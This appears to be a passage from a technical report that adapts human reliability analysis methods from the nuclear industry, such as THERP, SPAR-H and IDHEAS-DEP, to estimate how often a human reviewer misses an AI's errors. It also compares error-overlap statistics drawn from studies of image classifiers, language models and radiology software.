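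Swain and Guttmann illustrate several dependence levels with an income-tax return. A man who takes his records to a tax firm may give it a figure that is wrong but believable. The firm has nothing to check it against, so dependence is complete. If he also prepares his own return separately, his errors in arithmetic and interpretation have zero dependence with the firm's.

Suppose he checks his own arithmetic instead of using the firm. They assign high dependence if he adds up the column in the same direction as before, and low dependence if he adds it in the other direction. If he waits a day, they allow zero dependence, because he will probably have forgotten the calculation. For errors of interpretation, they assign high or complete dependence even after the delay, because he is likely to read an ambiguous instruction the same way again.

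The example applies fairly well to AI advice. A reviewer who sees only the AI's summary of a medical record is like the tax firm. Following the AI's reasoning line by line is like adding the column in the same direction, while working from the original record by a different route is like adding it the other way. But if the AI and the reviewer both work from the same ambiguous guideline, they may make the same error even if the reviewer reads separately.

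In *Lessons Learned from Dependency Usage in HERA*, Whaley, Boring and colleagues (2007) draw on their work with a system for classifying human errors in nuclear event reports. They find that analysts often calculate a dependence level without first asking whether there is any dependence, which makes the error probabilities too high. They also note that THERP's instructions are for the subtasks of one task, but analysts apply them to separate tasks as well.

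In their view, dependence comes mostly from what people know and expect. Actions by the same crew, in the same room and close in time, can still be independent if they belong to unrelated jobs, while people who work months apart can make dependent errors if they share a mistaken belief about the plant.

### One person checking another

Swain and Guttmann consider complete dependence between two people unusual, and zero dependence even more unusual. If the analyst knows how accurate the first person is and thinks the checker is about as good, the analyst can use the same error probability for both and then adjust for dependence. With their general error probability of 0.003, zero dependence gives a joint error probability of 9 in a million, which they call "unbelievably low" for most human actions. Low dependence raises it to about 150 in a million, which they find more realistic.

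THERP also calls for analysts to reconsider the dependence level whenever the joint probability that a person and their checker both err is suspiciously low. The level, the basic error probabilities or both may be wrong.

The nuclear industry later expressed this kind of suspicion as a minimum probability. Presley, Parry and colleagues (2016), in *Use of Minimum Bounds for Joint Human Error Probabilities in PRA*, trace it to US guidance suggesting that the combined probability of all the human failures in one accident sequence should not go below about 1 in 100,000 without justification. The stated reason was that analysts can't rule out causes they don't usually model, such as a heart attack. Presley and colleagues think the minimum may have been meant to prompt analysts to look again for hidden dependence, but analysts have often treated it as an absolute limit.

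EPRI's *Establishing Minimum Acceptable Values for Probabilities of Human Failure Events* (2010), a report from the US electricity industry's research institute, reviews several such minimums and finds no objective evidence for any of them. For AI advice too, the number is best used as a prompt to recheck the analysis. A claim that the AI and the reviewer fail together once in a million cases deserves close scrutiny, but a result above 1 in 100,000 is no evidence that the dependence level is right. The joint failure probability in the running example is far above 1 in 100,000 even with zero dependence.

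The handbook also has a table of the probability that a checker misses an error. For an inspection like Joe's on the assembly line, the usual figure is one miss in ten. These figures are already conditional on someone having made an error, so the analyst should use them in place of *q*(wrong). Using them as the *k* in a dependence equation would apply the adjustment twice.

Bell and Swain describe a case that is closer to a reviewer with AI advice. Two operators are in a control room after a leak of reactor coolant. One works the safety panels while the other is mostly busy on the telephone, directing someone elsewhere in the plant. Bell and Swain assign high dependence because the man on the telephone will largely trust the operator at the panels to do the job correctly, but they still judge that he will catch about half of that operator's errors. The level depends on how much attention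 the checker can spare and how strongly he expects the other to be right, and very little on the two men's skills.

### A level for a reviewer with AI advice

In the running example, the reviewer sees the case and the AI's advice together on one screen. Suppose nobody has measured *q*(wrong) and the analyst doesn't trust a direct guess at it.

The analyst first needs a value for *k*. Swain and Guttmann's guidance doesn't help here because it doesn't separate shared difficulty from influence. Whaley and colleagues make a similar distinction by recording shared conditions, not dependence, when the same poor conditions cause two otherwise unrelated errors. Following them, the analyst would use the 22% error rate on the cases the AI gets wrong and choose a level for influence alone. If only the overall rate of 10% is available, the level has to cover both shared difficulty and influence.

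Zero dependence is wrong because the reviewer sees the AI's advice, and complete dependence is wrong because the reviewer can also see the original case and has time to look at it. Complete dependence would be the better choice if the screen showed only the AI's summary, or if reviewers routinely clicked "accept" without opening the case.

The guidelines on time, space and function all lead to a higher dependence level, because the advice appears beside the case, at the moment of decision, and answers the same question as the human. The same is true of almost any AI system with a human check, good or bad. Swain and Guttmann wrote these guidelines mainly for one operator doing several tasks, where forgetting one valve means forgetting its neighbour. A check requires two answers to the same question, so the guidelines do little to distinguish a careful reviewer from a careless one.

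Similarity is harder to judge because an AI has no job title or responsibility, though it does have something like training. If its developers trained it on decisions by people like the reviewer, it may have picked up their habits, which would justify a higher level. An analyst could just as reasonably argue for a lower level because a machine and a person are so different, and the handbook gives no basis for choosing between the two arguments.

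The guidelines also leave out much of what designers of AI tools would want to know, such as how an analyst should change the level if the AI displays its confidence, explains its answer, or has been right the last two hundred times, or if the reviewer must commit to an answer first. Later methods address some of the gaps in THERP. SPAR-H turns part of the judgment into a checklist, and the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, has developed a model of how one failure changes the context for the next.

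The analyst has to compare the reviewer with the worked cases. The reviewer is more like the operator on the telephone than the man adding his column in the other direction, which suggests the high level. Moderate is also defensible if the reviewer has plenty of time and often disagrees with the AI, but high is the better choice under the rule for doubtful cases. The results for both values of *k* are as follows.

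| Level | *q*(wrong), from *k* = 10% | Joint failure | *q*(wrong), from *k*(wrong) = 22% | Joint failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 14.5% | 0.7% | 26% | 1.3% |
| Moderate | 23% | 1.1% | 33% | 1.7% |
| High | 55% | 2.75% | 61% | 3.1% |

The true value in the example is 2.5%, and assuming high dependence gives an estimate close to it from either starting point. This agreement isn't evidence for the method, because the 2.5% is based on an assumed 50%. Only data can show whether a single dependence level can describe a reviewer who becomes more likely to choose the wrong answer after seeing wrong advice.

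Until there are data, the analyst should also report the result for the neighbouring level. Swain and Guttmann run the same kind of test on a three-valve system that needs the third valve and at least one of the other two to work. Changing the dependence between the human tasks from zero to high raises the system's failure probability only from 0.011 to 0.014, because the third valve accounts for most of the failures either way. A system with a single reviewer checking an AI has no equivalent of the third valve, and the choice between moderate and high dependence changes its joint failure rate by a factor of 2.4 with the overall *k*, or 1.8 with *k*(wrong).

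## Other human reliability schemes for dependence

An analyst who can't choose between THERP's moderate and high levels may prefer SPAR-H (Standardized Plant Analysis Risk-Human Reliability Analysis), which Idaho National Laboratory developed for the NRC and which leaves less to judgment. The analyst uses a table to select one of THERP's levels based on whether the same crew was responsible for both failures, whether the failures were close in time, whether they happened in the same place, and whether the crew received additional cues before the second one. The analyst then uses the THERP equation for that level.

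| Crew | Time | Location | Level without additional cues | Level with additional cues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same | Close | Same | Complete | Complete |
| Same | Close | Different | High | High |
| Same | Not close | Same | High | Moderate |
| Same | Not close | Different | Moderate | Low |
| Different | Close | Either | Moderate | Moderate |
| Different | Not close | Either | Low | Low |

When a reviewer sees the case and the AI's advice on one screen, time and location are easy to rate, and cues make no difference. Dependence is then complete if the AI belongs to the reviewer's "crew" and moderate if it doesn't. In the running example, starting from the reviewer's 22% error rate on the cases the AI gets wrong, the joint failure rate is 5% under complete dependence and 1.7% under moderate dependence.

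Complete dependence would mean that the reviewer never catches an error, so "different crew" is the only usable answer for most systems. But that answer assigns moderate dependence to every reviewer who gets advice at the moment of decision, whether or not they review it carefully.

SPAR-H also sets minimum levels of dependence for a series of checks. If an error is the third in the sequence, dependence is at least moderate, and if it is the fourth, at least high. With AI advice, the AI's error comes first and the reviewer's second, so the rule sets no minimum for the reviewer, but it could apply to a second reviewer. In the running example, 2.5% of cases get past the AI and the first reviewer. A second reviewer with an independent 10% error rate would reduce that to 0.25%, but moderate dependence would reduce it only to 0.57%.

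*Guidance on Dependence Assessment in SPAR-H* (Whaley and Kelly, 2012) limits the rule to a checker who stands beside the operator as part of a recovery, and whose relationship with the operator gives a psychological reason for dependence. An example is two people who know and trust each other and do the check without a form. Two clerks approving AI recommendations at the same desk might qualify, but a radiologist who reads the X-rays alone the next day would not.

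### Dependence as a lasting wrong mindset

THERP deals with small tasks such as pressing buttons and turning switches, where dependence is normal and an analyst has to justify assuming independence. SPAR-H deals with *human failure events*, which are failures of whole jobs, such as failing to notice that a reactor is losing water. For these events, Whaley and Kelly make independence the default, and the analyst needs a "compelling reason" to add any dependence.

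One error usually makes the next more likely because a wrong mindset lasts from one event to the next. People interpret new information to fit what they already believe, and revise that belief only when something contradicts it strongly enough. Until then, they keep acting on the same mistake. An operator who has misdiagnosed the situation is therefore more likely to fail at the next task, but one who understands it and just turns the wrong switch is not.

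Anything that makes people look at the situation afresh can break this kind of dependence, whether an alarm, a colleague or even a restroom break. But information that the operator explains away has no effect. (This emphasis on information fits badly with SPAR-H's own table, where additional cues change the level in only two of the eight combinations of crew, time and location. Whaley and Kelly tell analysts to depart from the table when they can justify it.)

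Whaley and Kelly's worked example is a real leak at a shut-down reactor. A relief valve stuck open, and the water level fell about 15 inches before the operators isolated the leak. In the NRC's analysis, core damage would have required the operators to miss the leak and then fail to inject water during the next 70 minutes. Whaley and Kelly put the dependence between those two failures at zero, because the falling water level would eventually disrupt the pumps and set off alarms that nobody could overlook.

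A rating of zero dependence seems overconfident. The operators in this scenario may already have disbelieved one set of instruments, and Whaley and Kelly list disbelief of instruments as a reason for dependence. Kichline, Xing and Chang (2021), in *Integrated Human Event Analysis System Dependency Analysis Guidance (IDHEAS-DEP)*, note that operators at Three Mile Island did not add water because they did not think they needed it.

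An analyst applying this guidance to an AI would need to know what kinds of error the AI makes and what the reviewer learns afterwards. The AI's advice can give the reviewer a mindset, although the AI has none of its own to carry into the next task. A coherent but wrong summary of a patient's case is likely to create such a mindset, while a dose with far too many zeros is not. The analyst can use a test set to estimate how common each kind of error is. A reviewer who decides with the case and the advice on one screen usually gets no later information.

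THERP's default suits checked AI advice better. Whaley and Kelly assume independence because the boundary between two jobs is a natural place for a mindset to break. A piece of advice and the decision about it have no such boundary, since both answer the same question, usually from the same evidence. Whaley and Kelly also say they cannot think of a case in the NRC's plant models where the second failure event is a check on the first, whereas in a checked AI system the second event is always such a check.

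### IDHEAS-DEP and the changed context

In the NRC's newer method, IDHEAS-DEP, the analyst works out how the first failure affects the people doing the second job. It might leave them with less time, misleading information or a wrong idea of the situation. The analyst then raises the probability of the second failure accordingly. Kichline and colleagues wrote the guidance for pairs of human failure events, so applying it to an AI's error goes beyond its intended use, but the steps carry over fairly well.

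The first step, *predetermination*, identifies cases of complete dependence or independence. Dependence is complete if both jobs use the same procedure, a fault in that procedure probably caused the first failure, and there is no chance to recover in between. An AI and a reviewer who apply the same misleading guideline could meet all three conditions. Otherwise the analyst checks whether the two jobs share a function or system, are close in time, or have the same personnel, location or procedure. If none of these applies, the two failures are independent.

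AI advice and its review share a function and are close in time. If the analyst takes the word "personnel" literally, they don't share personnel, but that reading excludes the entry on groupthink, which would be useful here. Location matters mainly through heat, noise, distraction and similar factors, so an analyst can usually ignore it.

In the second step, *screening*, the analyst goes through a list of possible effects for each relationship, strikes out those that don't apply, and rates the rest low, medium or high. Each rating has a probability. For wrong advice, three effects are plausible:

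- The advice gives the reviewer a wrong mental model. The value is 5% for a mere bias towards the wrong answer and 30% for a wrong model that arises because the two tasks involve closely linked thinking.
- The advice hides a cue, as when an AI summary leaves out the abnormal test result. If the reviewer has to infer what is missing, the value is 20%.
- The advice uses up time, perhaps because the reviewer has false alarms to dismiss. If this leaves enough time for the job but less than twice enough, the value is 10%.

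The analyst combines them with the reviewer's own error rate:

P(reviewer wrong, given AI wrong) = 1 − (1 − *k*)(1 − *d*₁)(1 − *d*₂)…

With a single effect this is THERP's formula with a different *d*. In the running example, starting from 22%, it gives the following results.

| Effects of the wrong advice | *q*(wrong) | Joint failure |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 1.1% |
| Bias towards the wrong answer | 26% | 1.3% |
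| Wrong mental model | 45% | 2.3% |
| Wrong mental model and a hidden cue | 56% | 2.8% |
| Wrong mental model, a hidden cue and too little time | 61% | 3.0% |

The starting value has to be the 22%, not the reviewer's overall 10%, because Kichline and colleagues tell analysts not to count conditions that would have existed without the first failure, such as a blurred X-ray. The added effects therefore represent only the AI's influence on the reviewer, and *k* must already include shared difficulty.

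The analyst can rule out the wrong mental model if there were opportunities to correct it, such as "diverse cues". Having the original record on the screen shouldn't be enough, because reviewers who follow wrong advice usually had the record in front of them too. Someone who wants to show that a system is safe might still count it as a diverse cue, which would bring the estimate back down to 22%. Kichline and colleagues say that an analyst who lacks the information to rule out an effect should keep it, and should rate it high if its size is unclear.

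In the third step, *detailed analysis*, the analyst recalculates the probability of the second failure from scratch with IDHEAS-ECA, the NRC's method for single human failure events. The analyst would represent wrong advice by giving worse ratings to factors such as familiarity with the situation, reliability of the information and complexity of the task. This takes more work, but it shows a designer which factor raised the probability.

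IDHEAS-DEP handles a second human reviewer better than THERP does, because the analyst can group the AI's error and the first reviewer's error into one earlier event. But it can't be used to estimate the benefit of correct advice, because Kichline and colleagues follow current practice and give no credit for an earlier success. In the model, a reviewer who sees correct advice therefore keeps the unaided error rate, and advice can only make the final decisions worse.

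The screening values come from IDHEAS-ECA, which describes nuclear plant crews. No single effect has a value above 35%, except running out of time completely. An analyst who believes that wrong advice alone misleads a reviewer half the time can reach 50% only by adding other effects.

### Bayesian networks

In *Causal Framework for Modeling Dependencies of Human Failure Events*, Hamza sorts current methods into those that use a scale of dependence levels, like THERP and SPAR-H, and those that link *Bayesian networks*. A Bayesian network is a diagram of variables joined by arrows. Each variable has a table giving the probability of its values for every combination of its causes' values. When an analyst enters an observation about one variable, a program updates the probabilities of the others.

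Cheng, Ramos and Mosleh (2026), in *Bayesian belief network-based HRA dependency analysis*, distinguish two kinds of causal dependence that correspond closely to shared difficulty and to influence. In *static* dependence, the same condition affects both actions, so failure on one is evidence that the condition is bad. In *dynamic* dependence, the first failure makes conditions worse for the next action, for instance by raising stress.

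For static dependence, the calculation is

P(reviewer wrong, given AI wrong) = sum over conditions of P(condition, given AI wrong) × P(reviewer wrong in that condition)

In the running example, a fifth of the cases are hard, but they account for 68% of the AI's errors. The reviewer's error rate on the cases the AI gets wrong is therefore 0.68 × 30% + 0.32 × 5% = 22%, as before. To model the advice's influence on the reviewer, the analyst needs a variable that the advice can change, such as whether the reviewer has accepted the AI's explanation. If wrong advice persuades the reviewer 36% of the time, the reviewer's error rate on these cases is again 50%.

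So far this is the same arithmetic in a more elaborate form, but it lets an analyst add causes that THERP can't include, such as the confidence the AI displays or the reviewer's workload. Each added cause requires more probabilities, and with five yes-or-no causes, the table for the reviewer's error has 32 rows to fill in.

Cheng and colleagues demonstrate the static kind on a crew that must open relief valves by hand after a power failure. They start with a 33.3% chance that stress is a problem and a 43.8% chance that teamwork is. Entering the observation that the crew passed on some information correctly lowers these to 32.3% and 43.0%. The chance of operating the wrong component falls by about 2%, from 4.566 to 4.468 in 10,000.

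Even that small change is too large. They divide by 1, reasoning that the success has already happened, but Bayes' theorem requires dividing by the probability that the crew would pass on the information correctly, which is 98.7% in their table. The correct figures are 32.7% and 43.6%.

The example also shows little about what happens after an error, because the crew's success was almost certain anyway and so is weak evidence about stress. If the crew had garbled the information instead, the chance that stress is a problem would rise from 33% to 79%, based on the same table. An AI's error could be just as informative about how hard a case is.

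### Minimum values and shared-cause events

All these methods can produce very small joint probabilities when there are several checks in a row, so some analysts impose a floor, often the 1 in 100,000 from US guidance. Presley and colleagues set out the case for and against a floor. The case for one is that dependence analyses vary a lot in quality, and no method includes every cause that could defeat a whole crew. Programs also discard very improbable sequences, so a mistaken assumption of independence can remove an important one before any reviewer sees it.

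However, a floor treats a plant with two chances to recover the same as one with five, and doesn't show how to improve either. It can also count one cause several times. Suppose two combinations of errors each get the minimum of 1 in 100,000 because an operator might have a heart attack. The total comes to 2 in 100,000, although a single heart attack would cause both. Presley and colleagues recommend leaving the floor out of the main estimate and adding it afterwards as a test. If adding it would change the decision, the analyst should study the sequences responsible.

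EPRI's latest method builds the floor into the model differently. The analyst looks for groups of actions that one misunderstanding could defeat, and adds a single event that makes the whole group fail (Thornsbury, Julius and colleagues, 2026, *Completion of EPRI Credible Dependent Failure Mechanisms (CDFM) Methodology*). Another event, attached to almost every action, represents causes that nobody has analysed. EPRI (2026) describes this as splitting each failure into an independent part, a part due to known causes and a part due to unknown causes. Because the floor is now one event, the model can count it once.

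This structure suits shared difficulty. If the AI and the reviewer work separately, a shared cause that defeats both in 0.7% of cases, with independent errors the rest of the time, would produce the running example's joint failure rate of 1.1%. The hard part is estimating the 0.7%. Thornsbury and colleagues offer two options. The first is to use the lowest probability of a thinking error in the group, provided the members are similar enough. For an AI at 5% and a reviewer at 10%, that would be 5%, which amounts to assuming that the reviewer misses everything the AI misses. The second is to analyse the shared cause directly.

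The method assigns a probability to one shared cause, a crew that concentrates on the wrong problem. The probability is 5 in 100,000 if the crew has more than an hour and 5 in 10,000 if it has less. The lower value was raised from 1 in 100,000, a figure based on EPRI's earlier guidance, because that figure is so uncertain. The higher value allows for help not arriving in time. Neither value comes from counted events. In April 2026, peer reviewers found no fundamental flaw in the method but asked for better documentation of how analysts identify the groups.

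With one reviewer, the probability of joint failure is usually far above any such floor. A floor would matter if someone claimed that four independent reviewers, each with a 10% error rate, reduce the AI's 5% error rate to 5 in a million.

Even then, the nuclear reasoning doesn't transfer well, because a reviewer's heart attack can't make the AI wrong. A more relevant shared cause of failure is bad input. Suppose that in one case in 10,000 a hospital files an X-ray under the wrong name, and the two patients need different decisions. If the AI and the reviewers all read that X-ray correctly, they will all be wrong about the patient, so adding reviewers will not push the joint failure rate much below 0.01%. This is a better floor than the nuclear one because a hospital can count its own mix-ups.

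### Proposals for AI advice

Skogstad and colleagues suggest that an analyst could rate an AI under the teamwork factor in Petro-HRA, a method for the oil industry, if people come to see the AI as more like a colleague than software. They add that this still sounds like science fiction. They would prefer to create new task types and factors for AI, because nobody set the existing values with AI in mind. They also worry that as the AI improves, reviewers may rely on it more and understand it less, until a person who is officially in charge has stopped checking. A single dependence level chosen when the system is new would not account for this change.

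In *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment*, presented at the probabilistic safety assessment conference PSAM 2026, Stein (2026) makes a similar argument about experts who use AI to review the safety of nuclear plants. Stein argues that even very accurate systems lead experts to verify less and consider fewer explanations, and that reviewers may take the AI's silence as evidence that nothing is wrong. An analyst could use this account of how influence could work to decide which effects to keep in an IDHEAS-DEP screening, but Stein doesn't give the size of those effects.

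Jafarli and Al-Douri, in *Identifying Human Failure Events (HFEs) in the Context of Aviation Incidents*, calculate probabilities by applying Bayesian networks to the 2019 crash of an Ethiopian Airlines Boeing 737 MAX, in which flight-control software repeatedly pushed the nose down because of one faulty sensor. In their model, high stress and poor attention raise the chance of operating a control incorrectly from 0.00029 to 0.0008. But the software moved the aircraft itself and gave the pilots no advice to accept or reject, and Jafarli and Al-Douri leave the AI's failure modes and error rates to future work. They take their probabilities from a thesis by Levine (2025). The thesis, *Expanding the Causal Logic Foundations of Human Reliability Analysis*, describes the field as short of validated models and data.

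Other recent work uses AI in the analysis. *Knowledge Requirements, Agentic Architectures, and Prompt Evolution for LLM-Supported Human Reliability Analysis* (Hildebrandt, 2026) examines how language models could help analysts with clerical work without inventing facts about the plant. *Comment on Research Information Letter Report* (Joshi, 2026) responds to an NRC notice about IDHEAS-DEP and proposes an AI-assisted version of dependence analysis. Neither addresses how often a reviewer follows wrong advice.

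None of these schemes or proposals gives a measured probability that a reviewer errs after wrong AI advice. The closest are the rough estimates by Yang and Park, whose simulator study involved no AI.

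## Measuring error overlap when reviewer and AI work separately

The human reliability schemes rely on the analyst's judgment for a number that a fairly simple experiment can measure. A reviewer and an AI work through the same cases without seeing each other's answers, and the experimenter compares both sets of answers with the correct ones. This gives *k*(wrong), which reflects the difficulty of the cases for both the reviewer and the AI, but not the AI's influence on the reviewer. Studies in which reviewers see the AI's advice can then measure how much that influence adds.

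### A table of 1,000 cases

Suppose the results for 1,000 cases look like this (the numbers are invented):

| | Reviewer wrong | Reviewer right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI wrong | 13 | 35 | 48 |
| AI right | 72 | 880 | 952 |
| Total | 85 | 915 | 1,000 |

Of 1,000 cases, the AI gets 48 wrong (4.8%) and the reviewer gets 85 wrong (8.5%). If their errors were independent, we would expect both to be wrong on about 1,000 × 0.048 × 0.085 = 4.1 cases. Both are wrong on 13, about three times as many. The reviewer is therefore wrong on 27% of the cases the AI gets wrong (13 of 48), compared with 8.5% of all cases.

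Researchers who compare people with image classifiers usually summarise such a table with a single number, *error consistency*. It comes from Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, who took Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement between two raters, and applied it to whether each answer was right:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

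"Agreement" here means that the reviewer and the AI are both right or both wrong. In the table, observed agreement is (13 + 880)/1,000 = 0.893. Expected agreement is 0.048 × 0.085 + 0.952 × 0.915 = 0.875. Kappa is therefore about 0.14.

A kappa of 0 means chance-level agreement, and 1 means that the reviewer and the AI are always right or wrong on the same cases. Kappa can't reach 1 when their error rates differ. If the reviewer had missed all 48 of the AI's errors, the other 37 reviewer errors would fall on cases the AI got right, and kappa would be 0.70, the maximum for these error rates.

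The table shows a threefold rise in joint failure, even though its kappa is only 0.14 against a maximum of 0.70. Järlevi, Lindbom and colleagues (2026), in *Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms*, use a common scale on which any kappa up to 0.20 counts as "poor" agreement. Kappa is small here because it divides the extra agreement (1.8 percentage points) by all the disagreement that chance would produce (12.5 points), not by the much smaller rate of joint failure expected by chance (0.4%).

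If both have the same error rate *e*, the relation is simple:

joint failures ÷ joint failures expected by chance = 1 + κ(1 − *e*)/*e*

With a kappa of 0.14, joint failure is 1.2 times the chance level when the reviewer and the AI each err on 40% of cases, 3.7 times when each errs on 5%, and 15 times when each errs on 1%. An analyst can therefore infer little about joint failure on routine work from a kappa measured on a very hard test without also accounting for the error rates.

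*Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meven and colleagues, 2025) offers another way to interpret kappa. Suppose one party copies the other's result, right or wrong, with some fixed probability, and otherwise answers independently. If their error rates are equal, kappa is the probability of copying. This is the same model as THERP's, with the copying probability as *d*. When the error rates differ, kappa needs a correction to give the copying probability, which is 20% for the data in the table. Because the reviewer and the AI worked separately, neither actually copied the other, so an analyst who fits *d* to data like these has measured shared difficulty and still has to allow for the AI's influence on the reviewer.

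### Which measure answers the safety question

Other fields summarise the same four counts differently.

| Measure | Calculation | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Double-fault rate | Both wrong ÷ all cases | 1.3% |
| *k*(wrong) | Both wrong ÷ AI wrong | 27% |
| Covariance | Double-fault rate − *p* × *k* | 0.9 points |
| Error consistency | Kappa, as above | 0.14 |
| Q statistic | (*ad* − *bc*)/(*ad* + *bc*) | 0.64 |

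In the last row, *a* is the number of cases where both are wrong, *d* the number where both are right, and *b* and *c* the numbers where only one is wrong. The statistician G. Udny Yule introduced Q in 1900, and researchers who combine classifiers later adopted it. Q runs from −1 to 1, with 0 for independence, and unlike kappa it can reach 1 when the error rates differ. But it reaches 1 too easily. If the reviewer misses everything the AI misses, Q is 1 whether the reviewer makes no other errors or hundreds.

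Statisticians who compare two diagnostic tests on the same patients usually calculate the covariance separately for patients with and without the disease. For those with it:

covariance = P(both miss, given disease) − P(AI misses, given disease) × P(reviewer misses, given disease)

Suppose 10% of patients have the disease. The AI and the reviewer each miss 20% of these patients and each raise a false alarm for 1% of the rest, with independent errors within each group. The covariance between their errors is then zero in each group. When the groups are pooled, however, both err on the same patient almost five times as often as their overall error rates would predict under independence, because sick patients are harder for both. The pooled figure is correct for that clinic but would be wrong for one where the disease is rarer, whereas the separate rates might still apply there.

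The double-fault rate directly estimates how often the reviewer and the AI will both fail, as long as the reviewer doesn't see the AI's advice. If the reviewer does see it, the analyst needs *k*(wrong) as the baseline. Kappa and Q are useful for studying whether two systems work in similar ways, but neither gives a failure rate.

The study by Järlevi and colleagues shows how much the choice can matter. An on-call radiologist at a Stockholm hospital read each of 3,902 head scans, and three commercial AI programs later processed the same scans. The hospital didn't have the programs at the time, so the radiologists can't have seen their output. There was bleeding in 176 scans, and the on-call radiologists missed it in 24. The table compares two of the programs, one anonymous and one made by Aidoc.

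| Among 176 bleeds | "AI-B" | Aidoc |
|---|---|---|
| AI missed | 64 | 17 |
| Both AI and radiologist missed | 21 | 7 |
| Expected by chance | 8.7 | 2.3 |
| *k*(wrong) | 33% | 41% |
| Kappa | 0.35 | 0.26 |
| Q | 0.89 | 0.71 |

The radiologists were a weaker check on Aidoc's errors than on AI-B's, and joint misses exceeded chance by a larger factor with Aidoc (3.0 compared with 2.4). Kappa and Q rank the two programs in the opposite order. For a hospital choosing between them, what matters most is the share of bleeds that both the program and the radiologists would have missed (second row), which was 4% with Aidoc and 12% with AI-B.

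The same study also reports a kappa of 0.81 between Aidoc and the on-call radiologist, which is a different quantity. It measures how often they gave the same answer over all the scans, most of which were clearly normal. The 0.26 in the table, worked out from the study's counts, measures whether they missed the same bleeds. (Geirhos and colleagues' term "observed error overlap" can mislead too, since it includes the cases both got right.)

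### People and image classifiers

Early results suggested that people and machines fail on quite different images. Geirhos and colleagues used data in which ten people looked at each picture for a fifth of a second and chose one of 16 categories. The most striking test used 1,280 images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. The kappa between people and a standard neural network, ResNet-50, was 0.07, compared with 0.33 between one person and another. It was 0.71 between ResNet-50 and a network modelled on the brain.

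Geirhos and colleagues conclude that people and these networks use very different strategies. They may well be right, but this is weaker evidence about safety than it looks. If a kappa of 0.07 held for a task on which people and networks each err 5% of the time, they would still fail together 2.3 times as often as expected by chance. The researchers also chose strange pictures to bring out differences. On silhouettes, networks that were better at ordinary images also made errors more like people's.

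*Human and AI Perceptual Differences in Image Classification Errors* (2023) again found that machines' errors resemble other machines' errors more than people's, even when the machines have different architectures. But images that people took longer to label, or disagreed about, were harder for both people and machines. Images that were hard for machines, though, gave people much less trouble. An analyst could therefore group cases by how much experts disagree about them and measure the human and AI error rates in each group.

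Newer models are larger and learn from images collected across the web. *LAION-C* (2025) tested such models on distorted images and found kappas between models and people of 0.15 to 0.45. The upper end is higher than the 0.33 between people in the 2020 experiment, but the images differ, so the figures aren't directly comparable. *LAION-C* interprets the range as evidence that large differences remain.

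Klein and colleagues then tested how precise these numbers are by reanalysing an influential comparison of 52 models with people on 17 kinds of distorted image, which had reported kappas without confidence intervals. They repeatedly resampled the trials to estimate how much each kappa could have varied by chance. People still agreed with each other more than any model agreed with people. But every model's interval overlapped with its neighbour's in the ranking, so the data couldn't show which of two similarly ranked models was more human-like. In a popular benchmark that ranks models by their resemblance to the brain, any of the top ten could have been second.

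### People and language models

Error overlap may be greater with language models, since they learn from what people write. Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026) point out in *Complementary Vulnerabilities* that a model trained on medical text may absorb the same rules of thumb that mislead clinicians. But models also fail in ways clinicians don't, such as inventing references or changing their answer when the same facts come in a different order.

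Much of the recent evidence is about kinds of error. *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (2026) finds that language models make much the same kinds of errors as people, in similar proportions. *Do LLMs Make Mistakes Like Students?* (2025) uses 3,202 school multiple-choice questions to test whether models that answer wrongly pick the wrong option that students pick most often. Both bear on whether a reviewer would find the AI's mistake plausible. Neither gives the rate of joint failure, because two parties can make the same kinds of mistake on different cases. The main measure in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* does not give that rate either, because it includes only questions that both models got wrong. The paper also finds that more accurate models make more similar errors, but it compares models with each other, so the finding may not extend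 to people.

*Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) comes closer to measuring this overlap. It asks people and models to fill gaps in everyday sentences, such as one about whether soup left on a table gets warmer or colder. In 15 of 22 combinations of topic and question format, one fairly small model, gemma-4-12b, correlated with individual participants as well as they correlated with each other. The paper notes that some of the "human" answers may have come from language models. Anyone who recruits reviewers online has the same problem, which would make the overlap look too large.

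Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026), in *Can You Trust What You See?*, had 136 lay people and four language models that can process images judge whether pictures were real photographs or AI-generated. The pictures resembled those people submit in small legal disputes, such as photos of damaged parcels and spoiled food. The set contained 200 real photographs and 1,200 fakes from six image generators. Across 999 images, the correlation between people's and models' correctness was 0.26 to 0.34, compared with 0.66 to 0.84 between models. All four models missed the same 39% of the fakes, about four times the share expected if their errors were independent.

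Tan and colleagues describe human and model errors as "largely uncorrelated", but their own detection rates point to a fair amount of shared difficulty:

| Image generator | People missed | Models missed (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Image-Plus | 7% | 2% |
| Hunyuan-Image-3.0 | 17% | 14% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 38% | 60% |
| GPT-Image-1.5 | 48% | 85% |
| Flux-2-Max | 49% | 80% |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 52% | 94% |

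Multiplying the overall miss rates (35% and 56%) predicts that a person and a model will both miss 20% of fakes. Multiplying the miss rates for each generator separately and then averaging gives 26%, even if their errors are otherwise independent, because fakes from better generators are harder for both. People and models never both misjudged a real photograph, because the models never called one fake, while people did so 36% of the time. A single correlation over real and fake images hides this difference between them.

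There is less evidence on medical advice from language models. Amoei and colleagues cite a comparison of physicians and models on 2,133 written cases, in which physicians' errors differed from models' errors more than the models' errors differed from each other. The comparison ranks the pairs by how much their errors differ but doesn't show how far any pair is from independence. As far as Amoei and colleagues know, nobody has published the four counts for unaided clinicians and a fixed language model on a hospital's own cases.

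### Radiologists and AI on the same scans

Medical imaging has better data, because hospitals can run a new program on old scans that radiologists have already read, as in the head-scan study above. *Enhancing Early Detection of Contralateral Breast Cancer in Breast Cancer Survivors* (Jung, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared a commercial program with the radiologists' original reports on the mammograms of 454 women who had developed cancer in the second breast. Both found 205 of the cancers, the program alone found 66, the radiologists alone found 38, and both missed 145.

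If the misses were independent, we would expect about 85 joint misses. The radiologists missed 79% of the cancers that the AI missed, compared with 46% of all the cancers. Kappa is 0.54, nearly four times its value in the invented table, but joint misses are only 1.7 times the number expected by chance. That ratio can't be much larger when the AI misses 40% of cancers and the radiologists miss 46%.

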